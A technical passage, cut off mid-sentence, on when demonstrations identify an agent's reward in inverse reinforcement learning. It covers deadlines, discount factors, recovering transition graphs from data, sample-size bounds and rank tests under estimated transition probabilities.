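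Kim and colleagues' counterexample fails this condition because all its actions have the same transition probabilities. But the condition is stricter than necessary. The gambling environment with unequal probabilities has two actions for three possible next states, and its reward is still identifiable. A robot that has four moves but might slip into any of the four neighbouring cells, or stay where it is, has five possible next states and can't meet the condition either, so the observer would have to calculate the rank of the full matrix.

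### Why a deadline helps

In an endless discounted problem, a single policy always leaves one free number per state in the reward. The graph test can still often find that behaviour determines the reward, because it considers agents with a deadline, which don't follow a single policy. In an endless problem, the agent faces the same future whenever it returns to a state, so it always chooses actions there with the same probabilities. If the reward is fixed and the episode is about to end, the agent has fewer steps left after every step, so the probabilities change.

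In the grid world with 100 cells and four moves, an episode of ten decisions has ten policies, one for each decision. A single policy supplies 300 numbers about the 400 unknown rewards, and all ten together supply up to 3,000.

The deadline doesn't help identify the reward if the reward can change from step to step. There would then be 4,000 unknowns, and Cao and colleagues show that the value function at every step before the end is again arbitrary, which leaves 1,000 numbers free. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) reached a similar conclusion for a dynamic discrete choice model in which utilities may differ from one date to the next, where adding a terminal date does not help identify them.

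A deadline may provide evidence at only one step. In the two-state example with no final reward, an agent with reward B, unlike one with reward A, almost always leaves state 1 at its last decision. One step earlier, being in state 1 next is worth exactly 10 more than being in state 2, or 9 more after discounting. This cancels the difference of 9 between the rewards for the two actions, so the agent chooses evenly, as it does at every earlier step. An observer whose recordings all stop one step before the end can't tell A from B.

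More often, the deadline's influence fades gradually. Kang proves that each step back from the deadline multiplies the largest gap between the values and those of the endless problem by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, at most about half a per cent of the initial gap remains after 50 steps. Choices made long before the deadline therefore add little information about the reward beyond what an endless problem would provide.

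The observer must also know how many decisions remained at each recorded choice. Suppose an agent with reward B makes ten decisions per episode and starts equally often in each state. If the observer pools all the steps, the agent appears to switch from state 1 about 55 per cent of the time, although it never switches with that probability at any single step. The observer also needs many episodes, as Cao and colleagues note, because each contains only one last decision.

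The final reward matters just as much. If an agent with reward B also receives 10 for finishing in state 1 and nothing for finishing in state 2, it chooses evenly at every step, exactly like an agent with reward A and no final reward. In general, a final reward of Φ(s) cancels the shaping term left over at the end of the episode. An observer who doesn't know the final reward therefore faces the same ambiguity as in an endless problem.

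The demonstrator also has to know the deadline. If the episode instead has a fixed chance of stopping after each step, the agent's prospects don't depend on how long it has been running. The chance of stopping acts like extra discounting, so the agent follows one policy throughout and the ambiguity returns.

### The demonstrator's choice rule

Kim and colleagues consider only objectives with a unique optimal policy. The graph test therefore doesn't apply to a perfect demonstrator, who may have several optimal policies.

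An entropy-regularised demonstrator's choice probabilities depend on Q/λ, where λ is the temperature, so doubling λ and all the rewards, including any final reward, leaves them unchanged. If there is no final reward and the observer doesn't know λ, demonstrations can determine the reward only up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The observer may learn that one difference in reward is twice another, but not how the agent would respond to an added reward of 1.

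The exact form of the choice rule is harder to check. In the economists' version, it follows from the distribution of the random shocks, which Magnac and Thesmar show can't be identified from choices alone. With Gumbel shocks, the difference in Q between two actions is about 2.1 times as large for an agent that picks one of them 99 per cent of the time as for an agent that picks it 90 per cent of the time. With normally distributed shocks, it is about 1.8 times as large. Either assumption can fit the same choices, but the inferred rewards differ by more than a scale factor.

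### Restrictions that demonstrations can refute

Some assumptions about the reward are testable because they leave too few free numbers to fit every possible policy. Cao and colleagues work this out for a reward that depends only on the state in an endless problem. Choose any action b as a reference. A state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some function v on states satisfies

λ log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

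for every state s and action a. With n states and k actions, these are n(k − 1) equations in n unknowns, so a solution may not exist.

In the two-state environment with "stay" as the reference, the right-hand sides of the equations for states 1 and 2 are γ(v(2) − v(1)) and γ(v(1) − v(2)), so the log-odds of switching in the two states must add up to zero. An agent that switches from state 1 with probability 0.8 must therefore switch from state 2 with probability 0.2. If it switches with probability 0.8 in both, no state-only reward can explain its behaviour, whatever the temperature or discount factor, so its reward must depend on whether it switches.

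Even if a solution exists, the reward may depend on the action, because shaping can turn a state-only reward into an action-dependent one with the same policy. With estimated frequencies, the equations will rarely hold exactly, so the observer has to judge whether sampling error could explain the discrepancy. When there is no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

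Demonstrations can also conflict with the assumption of a fixed reward in an episode with a deadline. Suppose there is no final reward and the agent chooses evenly in both states at its last two decisions. The last decision shows that "stay" and "switch" give equal rewards within each state, and the decision before it shows that rewards are also equal across the two states. If the reward is fixed, it must then be the same for every state and action throughout the episode, so the agent should choose evenly at every earlier step. If it doesn't, at least one assumption is false, but the data don't show which. The reward may have changed during the episode, or the agent may have expected something at the end that the observer didn't know about.

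### The discount factor

In an infinite-horizon problem with no restrictions on the reward, demonstrations can't refute any discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar prove that for any discount factor, shock distribution and utility of one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the observed choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in the extreme case of a zero discount factor, setting the reward to log π(a|s) always fits the behaviour perfectly.

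Suppose an agent with λ = 1 switches from state 1 with probability 0.8 and from state 2 with probability 0.2. If γ = 0, its immediate reward is higher for switching in state 1 and for staying in state 2. If γ = 0.9, its reward may instead depend only on the state and be 1.54 higher per step in state 2 than in state 1. If the environment is then changed so that both actions in state 1 lead back to state 1, the agent with γ = 0 still chooses "switch" there 80 per cent of the time, while the agent with γ = 0.9 and the state-only reward chooses each action half the time.

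In this environment, a deadline doesn't let the observer identify the reward without knowing the discount factor γ, even though the graph passes the test because the agent can stay in place. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and is higher by D in state 2, with no final reward. At the last decision, the agent is equally likely to head for either state. At every earlier decision, the odds that it heads for state 2 are e^(γD). The observer can therefore work out the product γD, here 1.39, but not γ or D separately. A discount factor of 0.9 gives D = 1.54, and one of 0.5 gives D = 2.77. Fixing the discount factor makes the reward unique up to a constant.

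Economists look for situations that change an agent's prospects but not its immediate rewards. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, discuss a study of prescription drug insurance in US Medicare. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching the $2,510 threshold, but a far-sighted patient approaching it late in the year would cut back sooner. If a given purchase has the same immediate utility at two spending levels below the threshold, any difference in behaviour at those two levels must come from concern for the future.

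Such an assumption, called an exclusion restriction, gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. Abbring and Daljord show that this equation can have several solutions, so the data may not determine the discount factor, though researchers often assume they do. In their example with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices exactly. The size of the agent's response depends on how much it cares about the future and how much its prospects differ between the two situations. The calculated difference in prospects also changes with the discount factor, so a patient agent facing a small difference can respond as strongly as an impatient one facing a large difference. Some problems do have a unique solution. Deciding when to replace a bus engine is one, because replacement resets the mileage and makes the future independent of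 the past.

A deadline can help if the observer knows more about the reward. Abbring and Daljord assume that one option has a utility of zero in every state. If the other utilities don't change over time, the last decision reveals them. Comparing it with the decision just before it then leaves at most one possible discount factor, the weight the agent gives to the future, provided that the agent's prospects differ enough to affect its choices. Comparing earlier decisions can leave more. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, do not fix the utility of any option. They study problems with no deadline and rely on properties that economic theory suggests, such as payoffs that always rise with some variable or show diminishing returns. These properties imply polynomial equations and inequalities in the discount factor,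 which can sometimes determine it even when the payoffs remain ambiguous.

Demonstrations may reveal that an added restriction is wrong. In the two-state example with a deadline, suppose the observer wrongly assumes that "stay" has zero utility in both states. The even choices at the last decision would then imply that "switch" has zero utility too, so the agent should choose evenly throughout. But it heads for state 2 with probability 0.8 at every earlier step, so no discount factor fits and the observer can reject the assumption. Abbring and Daljord warn, however, that some discount factor and set of utilities may still fit the data perfectly under a false restriction. The observer then can't detect the error from the choices and has to defend the restriction on other grounds.

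## Can the transition graph be recovered from demonstrations?

Both of Kim and colleagues' graph algorithms take the environment as input, so an observer who has only recordings of the demonstrator must first work out which transitions are possible.

The transition graph is easy to recover from unlimited data if every state-action pair keeps recurring, because the observed proportions of next states then converge to the transition probabilities, as Cao and colleagues note. A deadline makes the policy change from step to step, but the transition probabilities stay the same, so the observer can estimate them by pooling all steps from all episodes. Recordings of other agents in the same environment also help, even if those agents have different rewards, because the graph doesn't depend on the reward.

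But the proportions converge only in the limit. After a finite number of steps, a transition that hasn't occurred may be impossible or rare, and its estimated probability is zero in both cases.

### What an incomplete graph can prove

Suppose the observer records states correctly and has a full list of the states and of the actions available in each. This list has to come from outside the recordings. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) require the same for statistical model checking, which uses samples to verify systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. They note that one unseen action can completely change what an agent can achieve.

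Each recorded step from s to s' under action a proves that the domain graph has an edge from (s,a) to (s',a') for every action a' available in s'. These edges form a partial graph, and every path in it also exists in the full graph. If the partial graph contains all the vertices and is strongly connected, the full graph is therefore strongly connected too. Extra edges can create new cycles but can't remove old ones, so if the partial graph also has period 1, the full graph does too. If the agent can reach every vertex in exactly T₀ moves using the recorded edges, it can also do so in the full graph. The horizon of 2T₀ calculated from the partial graph is therefore sufficient for the full graph, though it may be longer than necessary.

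The observer can therefore establish that the graph is coverable before seeing every transition. In the environment with A, B1, B2 and a wait action, suppose the observer has seen the agent wait, go to B1 and go to B2, but never return. These recordings are enough to show that the graph is coverable, because the two-move routes to its five vertices never use the return actions. More generally, if the agent can stay put in the starting state, the observer needs one recording of it doing so and one recorded route to each other state. In a deterministic grid world with 100 cells and 400 state-action pairs, 100 transitions can be enough. Calculating the rewards takes more data.

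A negative verdict, however, can change with more demonstrations. If the observer has never seen the agent stay in A, the recorded graph has period 2, but seeing it stay there once would reduce the period to 1. Similarly, if a state on the list never appears in the recordings, the agent may just go there rarely, or it may be unable to reach that state before the deadline. If it can't reach the state in time, these demonstrations can't identify the state's reward.

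### Deterministic and random environments

If the observer knows that the environment is deterministic, one visit to each state-action pair reveals the whole graph, because each pair has only one possible next state. The observer can then confirm or rule out reward identifiability under Kim and colleagues' other assumptions.

Kueffner and colleagues describe a more general version of this situation, in which the observer knows how many next states each pair has but not which ones. Once that many different next states have appeared for a pair, the observer has seen them all. In the deterministic case, the number is always one.

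Demonstrations can refute determinism but can't confirm it. Two different outcomes of the same action in the same state are enough to refute it. But if an action has a second outcome with probability 0.01, there is still a chance of about 5 per cent that 299 trials all give the first one. Confidence in determinism therefore has to come from other knowledge, such as the rules of a game or how a maze is built.

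If the environment may be random, demonstrations can show that the transition graph passes the coverability test, but passing doesn't guarantee that the reward is identifiable. For example, an environment in which every next state is equally likely, whatever the agent does, passes the test although its reward is ambiguous. The observer would also have to check a condition that depends on the transition probabilities, such as full action-rank. Failing the test would show that the reward isn't identifiable, at least when the graph is strongly connected or there is only one starting state, because coverability is then necessary whether or not the transitions are random. But demonstrations alone can't establish that the graph fails.

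### How many trajectories reveal every pair?

Let p be the probability that one trajectory includes the rarest state-action pair. If the trajectories are independent, the chance that N of them all miss a given pair is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). There are |S||A| pairs, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so the chance of missing at least one pair is at most |S||A|e^(−pN). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

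N ≥ ln(|S||A|/δ) / p.

With 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 7.6, so p = 0.01 requires about 760 trajectories. This number depends mainly on how rare the rarest pair is, since halving p doubles it, while doubling the number of pairs adds only about 70 trajectories.

An entropy-regularised demonstrator rarely tries bad actions. By the policy formula, an action whose Q is 10 units below the value of the state has probability e^−10 at temperature 1, or about 0.000045. If every trajectory passes through that state once, the observer needs about 167,000 trajectories to see the action. At temperature 2, the probability is e^−5 and about 1,130 trajectories are enough. If only one trajectory in ten reaches the state, both trajectory counts are ten times as high.

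This makes the calculation circular. How rarely the demonstrator takes an action depends on Q, which depends on the reward the observer is trying to infer. So the observer can't work out in advance how many trajectories to collect without already knowing something about the reward. With a full list of pairs, however, the observer can tell when every pair has appeared.

Assuming a limit on the size of the rewards also avoids the circularity, but the number of trajectories needed for a guarantee then grows exponentially with episode length. Suppose all rewards lie within a range of width R, each state has k actions, and episodes have H decisions with γ = 1 and no final reward. Comparing the highest possible value of a state with the lowest possible Q shows that every action has a probability of at least e^(−HR/λ)/k. With four actions, R = 1 and λ = 1, this bound is about 0.0017 for episodes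 of five decisions. If every trajectory reaches every state, about 4,500 trajectories are guaranteed to be enough for the same 100 pairs. For episodes of ten decisions, the guarantee needs about 670,000.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derive almost the same formula for a different purpose, which is to calculate an average of the rewards compatible with the demonstrations. For a perfect demonstrator who always takes the same action in each state, this average depends only on which states the demonstrator visits and what it does there. They recover the average exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from ln(n/δ)/p trajectories, where n is the number of states the demonstrator visits and p is the chance that one trajectory reaches the rarest of them. They require each trajectory to have at least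 as many steps as the environment has states, so that p can't be zero.

Their formula counts states rather than state-action pairs because this demonstrator uses only one action in each state. So it measures how quickly the observer learns the demonstrator's behavior, not the environment's transition graph. If a perfect demonstrator never takes the second-best action, the observer can't learn from the demonstrations where that action leads, however many trajectories it collects.

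For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, Lazzati and Metelli have to estimate the logarithm of each action's probability. This adds two factors to their guarantee, the inverse of the smallest action probability and the inverse square of the permitted error. With 100 pairs, δ = 0.05, a permitted error of 0.1, and a value of 0.01 for the chance of reaching the rarest state times the smallest action probability, the guarantee requires about 13 million trajectories. That number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Seeing every pair once takes only about 760. The user must also supply a lower bound on the action probabilities, which brings back the circularity.

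### Assuming a minimum transition probability

Better demonstrations would not make a negative verdict provable in a random environment. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove a closely related result, that a learner cannot certify that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability one, even if the learner can restart the process at any time. In their example, a state leads to the target with probability ε and otherwise back to itself. Until the learner sees the agent leave that state, the data look the same as if the agent were trapped there.

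If the process always passes through that state, a correct certificate with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 299 samples when ε = 0.01 and about 30,000 when ε = 0.0001. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no sample size based only on the states, the actions and the desired confidence is always enough. The same argument applies to the period of a graph if the only transition from a state to itself has probability ε.

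The usual remedy is to assume a known minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses this assumption for Markov chains, which are random processes without choices. In its example, a path keeps moving between states t and u and seems stuck there. If there is an undiscovered exit, the chance of eventually reaching the goal is 1 instead of 0.5. With p_min = 0.01, the chance of having missed an exit after k visits to each state is at most 0.99^k, so about 500 visits to each give more than 99 per cent confidence. The number of visits needed per state does not grow with the size of the set of states where the path seems stuck, because any exit must leave from a particular state, where the observer would have to miss it k times.

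The same reasoning applies to the graph test. Suppose the recorded graph contains all the vertices, is strongly connected and has period 2. The observer divides the vertices into the two groups that the agent alternates between, then waits until every state-action pair has occurred k more times. The negative verdict can be wrong only if some pair has a transition that breaks the alternation but did not occur in those k visits. The chance of this is at most (1 − p_min)^k, so with p_min = 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk of error, 299 visits to each pair are enough. Visits before the observer has settled on the groups don't count, just as Daca and colleagues exclude the steps in which they discover a set that might be closed. If a later transition breaks the alternation, the observer has to restart the count and allow a smaller risk of error.

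The table applies this to 100 pairs, assuming the rarest pair occurs at most once per trajectory. The numbers in the middle column are enough to complete the graph of a deterministic environment with 95 per cent probability.

| Chance that a trajectory includes the rarest pair | Trajectories sufficient to see every pair once | Average number of trajectories for 299 visits to the rarest pair |
|---|---|---|
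| 0.1 | 76 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 760 | 30,000 |
| e^−10 | 167,000 | 6.6 million |

An observer who knows the minimum transition probability, p_min, still can't predict how long this will take. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) puts the smallest chance that a simulation triggers a given transition at p_min to the power of the number of states. With 25 states and p_min = 0.01, that is 10^−50, even before allowing for a demonstrator who avoids some actions. Counting actual visits is far more practical than collecting a number of trajectories calculated from this worst case.

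Sometimes the observer wants the complete set of possible transitions rather than just the period. Kueffner and colleagues describe a rule for this, which also appears in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024). For each pair, the observer calculates a lower confidence bound on the probability of every next state seen so far. Once these bounds add up to at least 1 − p_min, the observer can conclude that there are no other next states. The rule can be slow when outcomes are evenly spread. With two equally likely next states and p_min = 0.01, both bounds must be within about 0.005 of one half, which takes tens of thousands of visits with standard confidence intervals.

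The observer also can't check a standard confidence interval after every batch of data and stop once it looks narrow enough, because the interval's stated error rate holds only for a sample size chosen beforehand. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work of this kind and replaced the intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the observer checks them.

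Whether it is reasonable to assume a known p_min depends on the environment. Daca and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, for which scientists typically know bounds on the rates. Kueffner and colleagues give the opposite example of systems with uncertain error rates, where engineers know which failures can happen but find it hard to say how rare they are. An observer who knows which transitions are possible doesn't need to recover the graph from demonstrations. In a maze, for example, knowing where the walls are may be enough.

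### Estimating what remains unseen

Without a known minimum, the observer can still estimate the total probability of what it has not yet seen. A classical method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of items that have appeared exactly once by the number of observations. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, show that this can fail badly when consecutive observations depend on one another. If a process tends to stay in the same state, few states appear exactly once, even when most have not appeared at all. In one of their examples, the method's estimate of the unseen probability is at most a quarter on average, while the true value is at least three quarters.

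Their own estimator checks whether each observed state appears elsewhere in the trajectory, ignoring a window of steps around the observation. Its mean squared error is roughly T_mix/n, where n is the length of the trajectory and T_mix is the mixing time, the number of steps the process needs to come close to its long-run distribution. If the demonstrator follows one fixed policy, the sequence of its transitions is also a Markov chain, so the same method could estimate what share of the demonstrator's future steps will use unseen transitions. A very small share would not rule out unseen transitions, and the share would depend on the demonstrator's habits, because an action it avoids contributes almost nothing.

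Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, construct a confidence interval for the mixing time, which measures how fast a chain settles into its long-run distribution. They use one path and don't need to know any of the chain's parameters. A periodic chain never settles, but their method can't test the period because it assumes that the chain is aperiodic and can get from every state to every other.

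They also assume that the process is reversible: in the long run, it moves from any state i to any state j as often as from j to i. This excludes the three-state example above, where the agent can go from C to B but not from B to C. Even under these assumptions, an accurate estimate can require a lot of data. In an extended version of the paper, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) prove that for some chains with d states, any method needs a path long enough to visit each state, on average, about log(d) × t times, where t is the relaxation time, a quantity closely related to the mixing time.

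Some learning problems don't require a minimum probability. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, 2026) gives a method for finding a nearly optimal policy without one, but the learner chooses its own actions, and every state must be reachable from every other.

### How much does a missed transition matter?

A transition that is rare enough to escape notice usually has little effect on the demonstrator's choices. Suppose that, in the environment with states A, B1 and B2 and no wait action, an attempt to reach B1 fails once in a thousand times and leaves the agent in A. Episodes start in A and have four decisions, with λ = γ = 1 and no final reward. An observer who has never seen the failure finds that the transition graph has period 2, and concludes that no data could reveal a change that adds 5 to the rewards in A and subtracts 5 from those in B1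 and B2.

Strictly speaking, this is wrong, because the failure happens only on the way to B1. The choice of destination now affects how long the agent can expect to spend in A, and Cao and colleagues' conditions show that the reward is identifiable. But the change barely affects the choice of an agent in A with two decisions left. If the agent fails to reach B1, it makes its last decision in A instead of B1, and the change makes this worth 10 more than before. With a failure rate of 0.001, the log-odds of choosing B1 rise by only 0.01, so an agent that was indifferent between the two destinations would choose B1 with probability 50.25 per cent instead of 50.

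The observer would need about 160,000 choices of this kind for the difference to reach two standard errors, and subtracting a further 0.01 from the reward in B1 would hide the change almost completely. But 3,000 attempts to reach B1 give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. The observer is therefore likely to correct the graph long before having enough data to benefit from the correction.

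A positive result can be just as fragile. If a graph passes only because the agent stayed in A once in thousands of attempts to leave, the reward may be identifiable in principle, but an observer with a realistic number of demonstrations still couldn't tell very different rewards apart.

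## What does a rank test need when transition probabilities are estimated?

In an endless discounted problem, one demonstrator's policy leaves one number per state free, however well connected the graph is. A second demonstrator can remove that freedom. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor and the transition law, so a reward change that has no effect on behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who have the same reward but different discount factors, or who face different transition laws. A reward change goes unnoticed only if it is potential shaping in both environments. This requires functions w and u on states such that

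w(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) w(s') = u(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) u(s')

for every state s and action a. Constant functions always satisfy this. If no others do, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

Rewards A and B from the two-state example produce the same even choices at γ = 0.9 but different choices at γ = 0.5, where future reward counts for less. An agent with reward A still chooses evenly, because A is constant. An agent with reward B now leaves state 1 with probability 0.98 and stays in state 2 with the same probability. Being in state 1 is still worth 10 more to it than being in state 2, but discounting reduces this advantage to 5 instead of 9. The advantage therefore offsets only part of the difference of 9 between the immediate rewards for the two actions, leaving a difference of 4.

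Two demonstrators' policies can also be incompatible with any shared reward. In the two-state environment, the log-odds of switching from the two states must add up to the same number at both discount factors, because future value raises one by exactly as much as it lowers the other. For the agent with reward B, the sum is zero at γ = 0.9 and 4 − 4 = 0 at γ = 0.5. If the agent had switched from both states with probability 0.98 at γ = 0.5, no shared reward could explain both policies.

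### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check because it refers to all possible pairs of functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a rank calculation. For each action a, let T_a be the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities from each state, and let I be the identity matrix. The observer writes I − γ₁T_a for the first environment beside I − γ₂T_a for the second, and stacks these pairs for all the actions. The resulting matrix has |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. The reward is identifiable if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

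Each column stands for one unknown, the value of one state to one of the demonstrators. Each row comes from setting the two expressions for r(s,a) equal to each other. For the two-state example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is:

| State and action | State 1, γ = 0.9 | State 2, γ = 0.9 | State 1, γ = 0.5 | State 2, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
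| 1, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2, switch | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Ten times the sum of the first two columns equals twice the sum of the last two. This linear dependence corresponds to adding a constant to the reward, and every such matrix has a similar one. This matrix has no other dependence, so its rank is 3, as required.

The matrix doesn't contain the policies, which the observer needs only afterwards, to solve for the values and compute the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition stays the same if any other smooth, strongly convex penalty on the policy replaces the entropy bonus, although the recovered reward then differs. The condition doesn't cover a perfect demonstrator, or one who takes the best action except for a fixed share of random errors, because the observer can't tell from such policies how much better the best action is.

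The condition is simpler if the two demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. The observer subtracts each other action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stacks the differences. The resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1. This condition doesn't depend on the discount factors, so any two different values will do. Rolland and colleagues point out that it is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. In deterministic environments, it therefore amounts to the linked-states test.

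The three-state environment in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A and C leads to B fails that test, because the rank would have to be 5 and its four state-action pairs give only four rows. Two discount factors therefore aren't enough there. For example, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, behaviour stays the same if we add 1.45 to the reward for moving from A to B, 1 for A to C and 0.45 for C to B, and subtract 1.4 for B to A. This change makes being in A worth exactly 1 more by either route. At γ = 0.9, the route through B gives 1.45 − 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.81 × 1 = 1, and the longer route through C also gives 1. The same holds at γ = 0.5.

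A demonstrator with any third discount factor would reveal the change and make the reward identifiable. Rolland and colleagues extend the matrix to three demonstrators by adding a third set of columns and the rows that compare the third demonstrator with the first. The required rank becomes 3|S| − 1, which is 8 here.

Rolland and colleagues found that the condition often held in their experiments. They drew 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. This is a fairly easy case, because random transition matrices rarely contain the coincidences that lower the rank. They also tested a gridworld with 100 cells and four moves, in which a move goes as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two demonstrators with γ = 0.9, one with α = 0.4 and the other with α = 0.2, were enough to identify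 the reward. So were two demonstrators with the same α and different discount factors. The recovered rewards matched the true ones up to a constant, but the calculation used exact policies and transition probabilities.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

No number of demonstrators identifies the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as weather, customer demand or stock prices, whose next value depends only on its current value and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. If a farmer's reward includes a bonus for sunny days, the bonus doesn't affect any decision because the farmer can't change the weather, even if the weather strongly affects which decisions are best. Rolland and colleagues prove that this remains true when the weather follows different patterns in different environments. If the variable has m possible values, the observer can add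 a separate constant to the rewards for each value, which leaves at least m − 1 undetermined constants besides the overall one.

A deadline doesn't help either, because the farmer can't change the number of sunny days before it. Kim and colleagues' counterexample is the extreme case, in which every next state is equally likely whatever the agent does, so the whole state is exogenous.

Rolland and colleagues give an example from corporate finance, using a standard investment model described by Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited. A firm decides how much to invest given its capital and a productivity shock that it can't influence. With 20 levels of each, the model has 400 states. For two environments that differ in how volatile the shock is, the matrix has rank 552 instead of the required 799, so 247 free numbers remain besides the constant. The exogenous shock guarantees only 19 of them. Capital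 also responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so with equal discount factors, a potential that depends only on capital produces the same shaping term in each.

Knowing more about the form of the reward can remove all of this ambiguity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. Rolland and colleagues add a column for each feature, and a second set of rows that allows a reward change only if it is a combination of features. The required rank is 2|S| + d − 1 if a constant reward is such a combination. If it isn't, the required rank is 2|S| + d, and the observer recovers the reward exactly, with no free constant. In the investment model, the features are sales, capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank is 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the reward is fully determined. No weighted sum of these three quantities gives a bonus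 that depends on productivity alone.

Features can make a second demonstrator unnecessary. Suppose the reward in the two-state example is a for being in state 2 plus b for switching. An undetectable change to a and b must leave the reward for staying in state 1 at zero, so Φ(1) = 0. The equations for the other three state-action pairs then give Φ(2) = 0, so one demonstrator is enough to determine a and b.

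### A rank test for one environment with a deadline

A single demonstrator can also be enough if the episode has a deadline, but Cao and colleagues' full action-rank test needs one row for every plan of actions, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab and colleagues avoid the list of plans by treating the value of each state at each step as a separate unknown. With no final reward, the equations are

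r(s,a) − V_t(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') = λ log π_t(a|s),

one for each step, state and action. They are linear in the rewards and values together. The observer sets the right-hand side to zero and finds all the solutions. The reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the reward part of every solution is constant.

In Shehab and colleagues' gridworld, which has 25 cells, four moves and 15 decisions, the new test uses at most 1,500 equations in 100 unknown rewards and 375 unknown values. The action-rank matrix could have about 268 million rows, one for each way to choose the first 14 actions. The new test also works for random transitions, and the observer doesn't have to establish weak identifiability first. The equations can also be used to check whether any fixed reward is consistent with the observed policy. If they have no solution with the observed choice frequencies on the right-hand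 side, no such reward exists.

The same calculation can include known features, because the observer only has to check which undetectable changes to the reward are also combinations of those features. Shehab and colleagues returned to the grid in which a wall makes the rewards along the left-hand column ambiguous. They assumed that the reward depends on the distances to a burger joint and a vehicle charging station, with unknown weights. The reward became identifiable in all four landmark placements that they present, exactly in three and up to a constant in the other. A constant remains undetermined, for example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then have the same sum in every cell.

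### Why the estimated rank misleads

All these ranks come from exact transition probabilities. Almost any small error in a rank-deficient matrix raises its rank, so an observer who calculates the rank from estimated probabilities will tend to find that the reward is identifiable even when it isn't.

Suppose each action in the two-state environment has its intended effect with probability 0.9 and the opposite effect otherwise. Two demonstrators act in it, both with γ = 0.9, so the second adds no information about the reward, and the true rank is 2. But the observer estimates the transitions separately from each demonstrator's recordings, and gets a success probability of 0.91 from one and 0.89 from the other. This difference is only sampling error, but it raises the rank of the estimated matrix to 3, so the test wrongly indicates that the reward is identifiable.

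The remedy is to measure how far the matrix is from losing rank. The singular values of a matrix describe how much it stretches vectors in different perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. In Rolland and colleagues' matrix, the smallest is always zero because of the free constant. The rank condition therefore holds exactly when the second-smallest singular value is positive. (The theorem calls it an eigenvalue, but the matrix is generally not square and the proof uses singular values.)

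Let ε be a bound on the error in each estimated transition matrix, measured by the most that the error can stretch a vector of length one. By Weyl's inequality, an error in a matrix moves each singular value by no more than the size of that error. Stacking |A| blocks multiplies the bound by at most √|A|, placing two environments side by side multiplies it by at most √2, and the transition matrices enter the calculation multiplied by the discount factors. The true matrix therefore satisfies the rank condition if the estimated second-smallest singular value σ satisfies

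σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the example, σ is about 0.029. The error in each transition matrix is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.02 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.036. Since σ is below the threshold, the observer is right to withhold the verdict.

The same reasoning applies to Shehab and colleagues' equations, once the observer leaves out the values of states that the agent can't reach at a given step. Each equation contains transition probabilities for only one later step, so errors in those probabilities change the singular values by at most εγ√|A|, however long the episode is.

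If σ exceeds the threshold, the observer can conclude that the reward is identifiable. If it doesn't, the reward may be ambiguous or the estimates may be too rough. More data can lower the threshold but can't eliminate sampling error, and any matrix without the required rank usually has matrices with that rank arbitrarily close to it. At best, the observer can show that the true singular value is below some small number. To prove that the reward is ambiguous, the observer needs other knowledge, such as that the weather doesn't respond to the agent's actions or that there are too few state-action pairs to reach the required rank.

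### How many samples does the guarantee ask for?

Rolland and colleagues also bound ε in terms of the number of samples. With L = ln(|S||A|/δ), the error in every action's transition matrix is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

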